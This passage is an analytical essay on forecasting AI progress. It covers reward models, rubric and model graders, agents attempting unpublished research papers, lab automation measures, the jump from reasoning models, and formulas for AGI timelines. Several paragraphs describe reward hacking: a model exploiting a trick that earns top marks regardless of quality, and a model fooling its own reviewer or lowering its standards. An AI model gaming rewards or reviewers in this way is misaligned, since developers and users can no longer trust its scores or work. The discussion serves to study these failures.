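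Anthropic also gives each new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run faster while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. No similar scale exists for the quality of a research question, so the claim that checkable skills grow faster rests more on the mechanism than on measured growth rates.

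### Substitutes for an answer key

Developers try to extend reinforcement learning by putting some other judge in the program's place. One substitute is a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and training fits a model that gives each answer a score, *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

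If the reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, it predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer A. The model can score millions of new answers without anyone reading them.

Problems arise when another model is trained to raise those scores. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that earns top marks whatever the answer's quality, such as an impressive but irrelevant list of references. A developer who inspects 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Over 100,000 attempts, the model in training is almost certain to produce the trick, and training then makes it more common because it scores well. A reward model can therefore be accurate on ordinary answers and still be a bad target for training. The developer can collect new human comparisons to remove the trick, but only if someone notices it.

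A rubric breaks a judgement into smaller criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with the best existing one. Each criterion is easier to check than overall quality. But a model can satisfy the criteria in ways their writers did not intend, and it gets no credit for qualities the rubric omits.

A high score on an agreed measure may also fail to carry over to the work people care about. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours of work. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale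 models.

A model grader is a language model that reads the work and gives a verdict, with or without a rubric. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its website and found that automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. That is useful because human engineers had missed those bugs, but Claude would still have missed the other two thirds. An incident eventually exposes a missed bug in code, but a bad research plan may never cause such an obvious failure.

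In self-verification, a model judges its own work. This can help because recognising a fault is often easier than avoiding it. But if training rewards the model for passing its own review, it can raise its score by lowering its standards. Keeping the reviewer fixed prevents this, but the model can still learn to fool the reviewer. Self-verification is therefore safest where the model's judgments can be checked against something outside it, such as a test or an experiment.

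### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study of agent reliability, tested how well agents handle research that a program cannot grade. They took the central questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting changes in the character of the data given to a model that works on tables.

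An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each question with six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed rented machines that kept crashing, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The human authors still rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six.

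Poor judgement accounted for much of the failure. The agent working on tables considered six approaches, ran small tests, and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five.

Both papers failed even though each agent could send drafts to a second agent, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it listed the fatal ones beside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When an outside reviewing tool was more lenient, they gave its opinion too much weight.

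Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may already be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, AI reviewers could supply the missing reward for reinforcement learning. But both papers the AI reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A simple first check would be to give the same reviewers the two human papers without saying who wrote them. The reviewers would also have to stay accurate after a model had trained at length to score well with them, which this experiment did not test.

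Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the core researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. When the researchers repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same faults. Sol did find a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data. Newer models have since replaced both models.

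Some of the faults had little to do with judging research. The agents forgot instructions as the harness compressed their history, which is a memory problem. The two Claude runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent, while Sol used up its budget in just over two days. The rejections therefore show that these agents could not do this research, but judgement may not have been the only obstacle.

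### What the laboratories report

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still make the hardest judgements, setting the priorities and deciding which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of what the company's research agents wrote was high-level planning.

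Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. That does not contradict the claim, because interns also work under supervision. A person could have intervened to rescue a failing task or because they had a small change of mind, so we can't tell from this figure how many tasks would have failed without help.

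OpenAI used its own AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This probably removed much of the work that is hardest to judge. The published success rates are therefore better evidence about tasks with a clear result than about research as a whole.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index is based on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. None of the work had reached AL5, where the system would also find the problem and decide what to do.

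Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the company's figures as the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the figures are not independent evidence, because Anthropic rated its own product from internal records, such as Slack messages, that outsiders cannot inspect. It also acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the figures will be too high.

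A measure that counts work above a threshold can also jump after a fairly modest change in the average level. If the automation levels of Anthropic's tasks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level, an average rise of about 0.8 of a level would take the share above AL4 from 1% to 26%. The index could even reach 100% at "leads" while people still chose every task and decided which questions mattered.

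METR published a more independent assessment in November, based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explained much of the increase. METR takes no payment for this work, but its staff disagreed on some points and Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish.

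The same METR review concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That fits the checkability argument, but the redactions make it hard to know which contributions METR had in mind, or whether AI fell short because of poor judgement.

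### Predicting which experiments will work

Part of research judgement does have an answer key, but it isn't available until an experiment is done. If someone predicts that an idea will work, running the experiment shows whether they were right. Researchers can therefore compare a model's predictions with the results of finished experiments and use the comparison to train it.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models had to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a tool that found related papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models, with 8 billion weights, on pairs of ideas whose results were known. The trained models passed checks for reliance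 on superficial cues, such as the length or order of the two descriptions.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether records of past experiments help a model predict the results of new ones. They collected 2,653 records from nine AI research projects, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each of a set of new changes would improve a system, with or without earlier records in its context window. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The last column is for a simple method that averages the results of the most similar past experiments.

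| Where the records came from | Claude without records | Claude with records | Averaging similar experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same project | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Other projects | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

If the gains roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means picking the better of two random changes about 68% of the time, and 0.77 means about 79%.

The simple method did badly with records from other projects because the same change can have opposite effects in different settings. For example, one project already used Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). A variant of Muon had mostly helped elsewhere, so the simple method predicted an improvement. The variant made results worse, and Claude predicted almost exactly how much worse without seeing any records.

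On one project, records improved the predictions much more than extra reasoning did. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89. Of 13 models tested on that project, the weakest with records did slightly better than the strongest without them. Wang and colleagues also used the predictions to choose 24 experiments in an automated search. The best improvement found was 15.8% larger with records from the same project than without any, and 11.6% larger with records from other projects.

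These results suggest that some of what people call research taste is knowledge of what others have already tried. A laboratory can supply that knowledge by keeping good records, including of failures. But the models were ranking existing changes by a measure somebody had already chosen, such as an error rate, which is different from deciding whether that measure is worth improving.

### A separate ability, or one that is hard to measure

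Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Its most direct evidence comes from 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. That 13-point rise is probably real, but it is only slightly larger than the difference of about 12 points that chance could produce with so few moments.

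It is also easier to improve on a person's mistakes than on their good decisions. At 127 other moments, when the person's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If one in five of a researcher's decisions were weak, a model that won 64% of the time on those and 20% on the rest would make the better choice about 29% of the time overall.

Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. A Claude model again judged the results. The company's example is finding out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Nobody knew the cause in advance, but Claude's answer was easy to confirm because the crashes stopped. Progress on tasks like this does not show that models are getting better at work whose quality remains a matter of judgement.

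The best evidence for a separate ability comes from the shadow evaluations, where the same model, in the same week, handled difficult engineering but misjudged what its own results showed. Kirgis and colleagues had also run pilots with reasoning switched off. Switching it on improved the literature reviews and the writing, but the main failures remained. The researchers disagree about the cause, and some blame faulty logic or a tendency to get stuck on an early idea rather than a lack of creativity.

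Each of the two readings may be right about a different part of research. Models have probably become better at predicting results, since those tested in 2025 did no better than chance and Opus 5 did much better than chance without any records, although the tasks differed. The evidence on how well models judge whether a question matters, or whether its support is strong enough, consists of two rejected papers and a redacted review, all from 2026. These show a lag, but not whether it is shrinking.

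Repeating the shadow evaluations would help, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to do so with more papers and newer models. If scores rose without special training in research judgement, that would favour Anthropic's reading. If the engineering kept improving while the papers still scored one or two out of six, developers would probably need a better way to reward judgement.

Even a lasting gap might matter less for AI research than it seems. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which needs little original insight. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended. If Anthropic is right, a few people could choose the research questions while AI did most of the rest. The AI would still fall short of AGI under any definition that requires it to do those people's work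 too.

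## What the arrival of reasoning models changed

Researchers can measure what the last big breakthrough did, but they can't measure in advance how much closer to AGI a breakthrough on judgement, or on any other gap, would bring us. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, when weak reasoning was a standard complaint about language models. Khoja and Hiscott think one more advance of that size, in continual learning, may be the only breakthrough AGI still needs. How much time such an advance would save depends partly on whether o1-preview raised ability once or also made later progress faster. A single jump brings all later milestones forward by about the same amount, while faster progress saves more time on more distant ones.

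### The size of the jump

Single benchmarks are a poor way to compare models from different years, because Epoch AI finds that the best models tend to max them out within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The method resembles the one psychologists use to compare people who took different exams. In a similar index for mathematics, Epoch's formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

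$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

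In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, o1-preview has a score of 135.8, which is 5.8 points above the record Claude 3.5 Sonnet held in June 2024, less than three months before o1-preview came out. The smaller o1-mini, released the same day as o1-preview, scored almost a point higher. How many months of earlier progress the 5.8-point gain equals depends on which earlier period you compare it with.

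| Earlier period | Points per year | Months equal to 5.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 23 |
| Epoch's line through record-setting models without reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 11 |
| Epoch's earlier estimate, late 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February to June 2024 | 11.4 | 6 |

The top row starts just after GPT-4's leap and includes almost a year in which no model clearly beat it, so o1-preview looks exceptional by comparison. The bottom row starts at the end of that slow period, which makes o1-preview look ordinary. The two middle rows are more reasonable because they average over slow and fast periods.

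The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, so at 6.4 points per year, the jump could equal anywhere from 4 to 17 months of progress. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model without reasoning, matched o1-preview's score in February 2025, less than five months later.

### A faster rate afterwards

Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The reasoning line rises by 14 points per year and the other by 6. On the day of o1-preview's release, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

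On the slower line, the record would have reached 150 in about June 2027 without reasoning models. If o1-preview had added 4.7 points and progress had then continued at the old rate, the record would have reached 150 in September 2026. GPT-5 actually reached it in August 2025. On these figures, the jump brought the date forward by nine months and the faster rate by another 13.

Two other analyses by Epoch also found a speed-up. One, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the scores of later models. It did this for the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code. On the first three measures, separate lines for models with and without reasoning did best, showing a jump with reasoning models and progress two to three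 times faster. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, though only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models. Several smooth, accelerating curves also predicted the first three measures well, so the data don't prove that progress changed abruptly.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that capabilities improved by 8.3 points per year before April 2024 and 15.5 points per year afterwards. The common claim that progress became about 90% faster comes from these figures. The 90% interval for the new rate runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one.

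METR's time horizons point the same way, but the size of the change depends on the tasks and the starting year. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave doubling times for its old and new sets of tasks:

| Starting year | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days multiplies the time horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Part of that difference comes from the new tasks, which lowered METR's estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5. But growth is also faster in the later periods when measured on the old tasks, so the speed-up is not just a result of adding new ones.

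The March correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) matters less. Even a 20% cut to recent models' horizons would undo only about a third of one doubling, out of seven or eight since the start of 2024, so the 89-day doubling time would become roughly 93 days. Anthropic's later estimate, in *When AI builds itself*, is about four months, closer to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

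These measurements cannot show whether METR's series jumped at o1-preview. In the old data, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes (interval 12 to 41), and the full o1, three months later, had one of 39 minutes (interval 18 to 84). The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* makes the broader point that the series shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to show one over a few months.

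### How much of this was due to reasoning

The April 2024 date does not rule out o1-preview as the cause, even though that model came out five months later. Epoch's method in that analysis required the slow and fast lines to meet, so it could not show a sudden jump. The fast line had to start rising early to reach the higher scores that followed. The separate lines from the later analysis, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024. The method could therefore have put the change in spring 2024 even if nothing had happened until September.

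The scores of models without reasoning are a better reason for doubt. Their record rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 a year later. That is about 11 points per year, not far below the 14 of reasoning models. Epoch's average for models without reasoning is only 6 because it includes the quiet year after GPT-4. If they had continued at 11 points per year after GPT-4.5, they would have reached 150 in about April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 did. Reasoning models therefore saved only eight months by this baseline, compared with 22 months by Epoch's average.

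Eight months may be too low, because some models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning probably benefited from the new method. DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned partly from the outputs of an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. But 22 months may be too high, because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so any other improvement since then, such as better training data, also makes the reasoning line steeper.

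Companies also used more reinforcement learning while letting models use more computing power on each answer. Meanwhile, frontier training runs were growing more than fourfold per year, by Patel's estimate in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast.

To separate the method from the extra training, Epoch AI estimated how much more computing power GPT-4o's initial training would have needed to match o1's scores. It used a curve fitted to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's earlier models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Across several models and tests, estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain, with a central estimate of tenfold. If training compute grows fourfold each year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

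This is evidence that the method was very effective, since reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training. However, about half the gain came from letting the model think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses it. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch also measured the gain on mathematics and science, where reasoning helps most, so 20 months is probably too high an estimate for general ability.

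The accuracy of these figures also depends on what a point on the index means. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A different scale could make the same history look steadier or more abrupt. METR's measure avoids this problem because it uses minutes of human work, but it mostly covers software.

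### Whether the faster rate lasts

A new training method can speed up progress temporarily because companies start by spending little on it and can raise that spending quickly. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training budget, two tenfold increases bring it up to the size of the original budget. After that, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post, predicts for this reason that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports on an earlier analysis in which Epoch also expected a limit.

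Growth in the index had not slowed by June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 that month, just above the 162.0 on Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models. The faster rate had therefore lasted at least 21 months, though the predicted slowdown could still arrive in 2027.

Some evidence suggests that progress has since sped up again without a new breakthrough to explain it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic found that the company's scores on its own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI but called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto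 freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's finding has some of the same weaknesses as the earlier comparisons. The index mostly measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in rate. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule that out, but outsiders can't test them. If METR is right, the rate can increase without a breakthrough on a named bottleneck, so it is harder to credit reasoning with all of the earlier speed-up.

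### How the method spread

Patel uses the history of o1 to argue that simple ideas take a long time to get working. He says that training a model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers sounds easy, yet it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1. The actual gap was slightly shorter. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, o1-preview followed 18 months later, and the full o1 after 21 months. Patel reasonably concludes that harder problems with less training data, such as computer use, could take longer.

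Rivals had their own reasoning models within months of o1-preview's release. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, just over four months later, with downloadable weights and a paper describing the training. R1 scored 139.7 on the index, higher than o1-preview but lower than the full o1. Google released an experimental reasoning model the day after R1, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February.

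Four months may understate how long the work took, because DeepSeek could have started before OpenAI announced anything. Still, a company that knows a method works can stop looking for alternatives, and a published method saves even more time. R1 also needed no equipment beyond what DeepSeek already used to train language models. A breakthrough that required new chips, or months of private records from real workplaces, would probably spread more slowly.

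The method also improved quickly. In April 2025, seven months after o1-preview's release, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, about 11 points higher than o1-preview. That rise was nearly twice as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview, so anyone who had judged the breakthrough by its first product would have underestimated it.

### Where it helped and where it didn't

The gains varied greatly by subject. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with similar models without reasoning, scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of benchmarks and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. They rose sharply on a mock version of a school mathematics competition, but barely moved on a test of creative fiction or on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken.

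Fiction has no answer key, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern, since several reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers. The share of benchmarks on which models improved is also a poor guide to the share of jobs at which they would improve, because benchmark designers prefer questions with clear answers, which suit reasoning training.

Scores under the psychometric definition of AGI also suggest that reasoning was only one of several things holding models back. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher overall than GPT-4, but only 13 of those points came from on-the-spot reasoning and mathematics combined. Khoja and Hiscott attribute much of the rest to support for images and audio and to a larger context window.

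### Earlier obstacles that fell

Before reasoning, another supposed obstacle to AGI had given way without AGI following. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." People know that "it" means the trophy, and would mean the suitcase if "big" were "small". These sentences, called Winograd schemas, seemed hard to interpret without understanding the world. By about 2020, language models got roughly nine in ten right, but newer models still make mistakes on other everyday questions, as the BrainBench results show.

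By April 2024, five months before o1-preview, AI had also approached or passed human scores in reading comprehension, image classification and competition mathematics, according to a summary of Stanford's AI Index reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. But models still had a long way to go in mathematics. Researchers replaced the old mathematics tests with harder ones, such as FrontierMath, and models have since come close to the maximum on those too.

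Optimists and sceptics draw opposite lessons from this history. Optimists see critics repeatedly naming something AI can't do, then moving on to something else when it can. Sceptics see tests that people thought required general intelligence turning out to need much less. The sceptics are right about Winograd schemas, which turned out to measure something narrower than common sense. The optimists are right about reasoning models, which gained an ability that earlier models lacked, but we can't infer from either lesson how many obstacles remain.

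### What to expect from the next breakthrough

A forecaster who expects an advance as large as o1-preview has some basis for assuming an initial gain worth roughly 6 to 12 months of ordinary progress, followed by rapid improvement and rival versions within half a year. There is less reason to assume that progress would also become permanently faster, because reasoning training had millions of checkable problems to use and plenty of room for more spending, while a method for learning on the job might have neither.

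The record isn't much help with dates either. The 18 months from GPT-4 to o1-preview are a single case, and they measure how long OpenAI took to solve a problem that turned out to be solvable. We cannot count the ideas that laboratories worked on for years and then dropped, because companies rarely announce those.

The next breakthrough might not show up on the same measures. Most benchmarks test what a model can do in a single session, so a model that improved over months in the same job might score no higher than one that didn't. Patel expects such a model to be far more valuable to employers than current ones. If he is right, the effect could appear in company payrolls before it appeared in the Capabilities Index.

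## Calculating how far one breakthrough moves a forecast

A breakthrough can bring a forecast of AGI forward by years or leave it unchanged, depending on the forecaster's method. Some forecasters extend a trend in measured ability until it reaches the level they think AGI needs. Others estimate how long each missing ability will take to appear. The calculations below use both methods. Inputs without a named source are illustrative, so the results show how the formulas behave, not when AGI will arrive.

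### Extending a trend

Suppose AGI requires a certain time horizon and horizons keep doubling at a steady pace. The time left is

$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the doubling time, and the logarithm counts the doublings still needed. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes seven doublings. At four months each, that is 28 months.

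A breakthrough could raise the current horizon at once or shorten the doubling time. A tenfold jump in the horizon equals 3.3 doublings, which saves about 13 months at four months per doubling. Cutting the doubling time from four months to three saves one month per doubling, or about seven months in all. If both happened, the total saving would be 17 months rather than the combined 20, because the jump leaves fewer doublings to speed up.

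The jump saves 13 months however distant the target is, as long as at least 3.3 doublings remain. The faster rate saves more time the farther away the target is, and less the later it starts. It would save ten months on a target of 20,000 hours. On a target seven doublings away, it would save four months if it began a year from now, after three of those doublings.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* relays a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points on Epoch's Capabilities Index correspond to about one doubling. A tenfold jump would be almost 17 points, nearly three times the gain that came with o1-preview. An advance the size of o1-preview would bring the forecast forward by a little under five months at a four-month doubling time.

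The choice of starting point can matter as much as the breakthrough. If the current horizon is 40 hours, roughly the working week reported for Astra, the wait falls from 28 months to 23 even without a breakthrough. But on OpenAI's own research tasks, the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, by Naam's estimate. From there, 2,000 hours is 13 doublings away, which would take more than four years at four months per doubling, and longer if that horizon continues to grow so slowly.

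The formula also assumes that the trend will continue and that it leads to AGI. *METR time horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI could max out the benchmarks without reaching AGI, the fast pace could be temporary, or AGI is on track for the late 2020s. Anyone who uses the formula to predict AGI is assuming the third.

A trend may also already include the effects of breakthroughs. Reasoning models helped produce the recent doubling time, so extending that trend assumes that similar advances will keep coming. A new breakthrough should therefore bring the forecast date forward only to the extent that it adds more progress than the trend already includes.

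### Waiting for several gaps to close

A trend in time horizons helps little in predicting an ability that the tests don't measure. The blogger chrhenning argues in *Continual Learning* that nobody can extrapolate from a memory score stuck at zero, so if AGI requires continual learning, any confident timeline is an illusion. Forecasters have since been able to measure some progress in the board-game results, though over only ten games. They can also estimate a waiting time without a trend, if the estimate is suitably uncertain.

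The simplest approach is to assume that a gap has the same chance of closing next month however long researchers have worked on it. The waiting time is then exponential, as in the half-life model of agents' failures. If the mean wait is *m* years, the chance that the gap is still open after *t* years is $e^{-t/m}$. With a mean of four years, the gap has a 22% chance of closing within one year and an 8% chance of still being open after ten.

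If AGI needs several abilities, it arrives when the last gap closes. Suppose researchers work on *n* gaps in parallel, and each gap has the same mean wait and closes independently of the others. The expected wait for AGI is

$$m\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With three gaps that each take a mean of four years to close, the first success takes 4/3 years on average, because any of three efforts could produce it. The next takes 4/2 years and the last takes four, for a total of 7.3 years. If somebody closes one gap today, the first wait disappears, which saves 4/3 years. In general, closing one of *n* gaps saves *m/n* years, where *m* is the mean time to close each gap.

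Researchers may instead have to close the gaps in sequence. For example, they may not be able to study how an agent improves over a year in one job until it can remember the job from month to month. In that case the waits add up, and each breakthrough saves the full four years. This table compares the two cases, in years, using an illustrative mean of four years per gap.

| Gaps still open | Expected wait, parallel | Saved by closing one | Expected wait, in sequence | Saved by closing one |
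|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 20 | 4 |

The average saving of 1.3 years for three parallel gaps combines a one in three chance of saving four years on average with a two in three chance of no time saved. Closing a gap early brings AGI sooner only if that gap would otherwise have been the last to close.

Forecasters usually give a median date instead of an average, but this makes little difference when there are several gaps. With three gaps, the median wait is 6.3 years, and closing one shortens it by 1.4 years.

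Gaps are unlikely to be equally hard, though. Suppose one gap has a mean wait of eight years and two others have mean waits of one year each. The expected wait for AGI is then 8.2 years. Closing the hard gap today would save 6.7 years, while closing one of the easy gaps would save about a month. Forecasters therefore can't learn much from news of a breakthrough unless they have a view on which gap is hardest.

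### Complications

Nobody knows which gap will take longest to close. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that continual learning is the eight-year gap and a 60% chance that it is one of the one-year gaps. A breakthrough on continual learning would then save 2.7 years on average, with almost all of that coming from the 40% case. The average should be lower if a workaround might make continual learning unnecessary.

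Two named gaps may also have the same cause. Poor memory, for example, could limit both long projects and learning on the job. If one advance would close two of three gaps, there are only two problems to solve. If each takes four years on average, counting the gaps separately overstates the expected wait as 7.3 years instead of six, and understates the time saved by solving the shared problem as 1.3 years instead of two.

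Unnamed gaps lengthen the wait. Suppose researchers have named three gaps, but two more exist and are already closing through general research. The expected wait is then 9.1 years, and closing a named gap saves 0.8 years. The two extra gaps might instead be hidden until the first three close. For instance, researchers can't test whether an agent would handle a difficult client well over several years if it forgets its clients. If work on the last two gaps starts only after the first three close, the expected wait rises to 13.3 years. Closing a named gap still saves 1.3 years, so a forecaster who missed the last two gaps could estimate the breakthrough's effect correctly but be wrong about the date by six years.

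Finally, turning a research result into a working product takes time. Suppose every gap takes another year of engineering after the first successful demonstration. With three parallel gaps, the expected wait becomes 8.3 years, and a demonstration today still shortens it by 1.3 years because the engineering can go on while the other gaps remain open. If only one gap is left, AGI arrives a year after that gap's demonstration. Patel expects continual learning to need years of improvement after its first release. If it needed five, AGI could not arrive until five years after that release, however quickly researchers closed the other gaps.

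### How often large advances happen

The four-year mean in these examples is hard to replace with a measured value. If we count reasoning models as the only standard breakthrough in the nine years since the Transformer appeared in 2017, the simplest estimate is one breakthrough every nine years. But if such advances arrive at a constant rate, the usual 90% interval based on a single event puts the average wait between about two and 175 years. The count also depends on how strictly we define a breakthrough.

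The chance of a breakthrough may also change over time. *METR time horizons* argues that companies can't keep increasing their spending on chips at the current pace much beyond 2030, because it would cost trillions of dollars. If progress depends on larger experiments, gaps still open by then could take longer to close than the exponential model predicts.

Progress can also be fast without any large advance. In METR's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, reported by The Decoder, 82 improvements together made training 33 times faster. If they had been equal in size, each would have made it only 4.4% faster. They were probably not equal, but many modest steps clearly can add up to a very large gain. However, the speedrun measures the time needed to reach a fixed result, so it is weaker evidence about whether small steps can produce an ability that models lack altogether.

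A sudden gain can also come from spending more, without a new method. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that larger or better pretraining explains much of that model's jump. Eight months of progress in two puts a company about six months ahead of its earlier trend. According to the analysis, later models may return to a slower pace if Anthropic just used an unusually large amount of computing power.

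The same method can help a company more if it has more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Hans Gundlach and others of gains in pretraining efficiency, meaning reductions in the computing needed to reach the same ability. Efficiency rose about 1.5-fold per year for small training runs and 2.5-fold per year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates would compound to about eightfold and 98-fold. A method that looks like a minor improvement in a small experiment could therefore be a large one at full scale.

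### A breakthrough as evidence about pace

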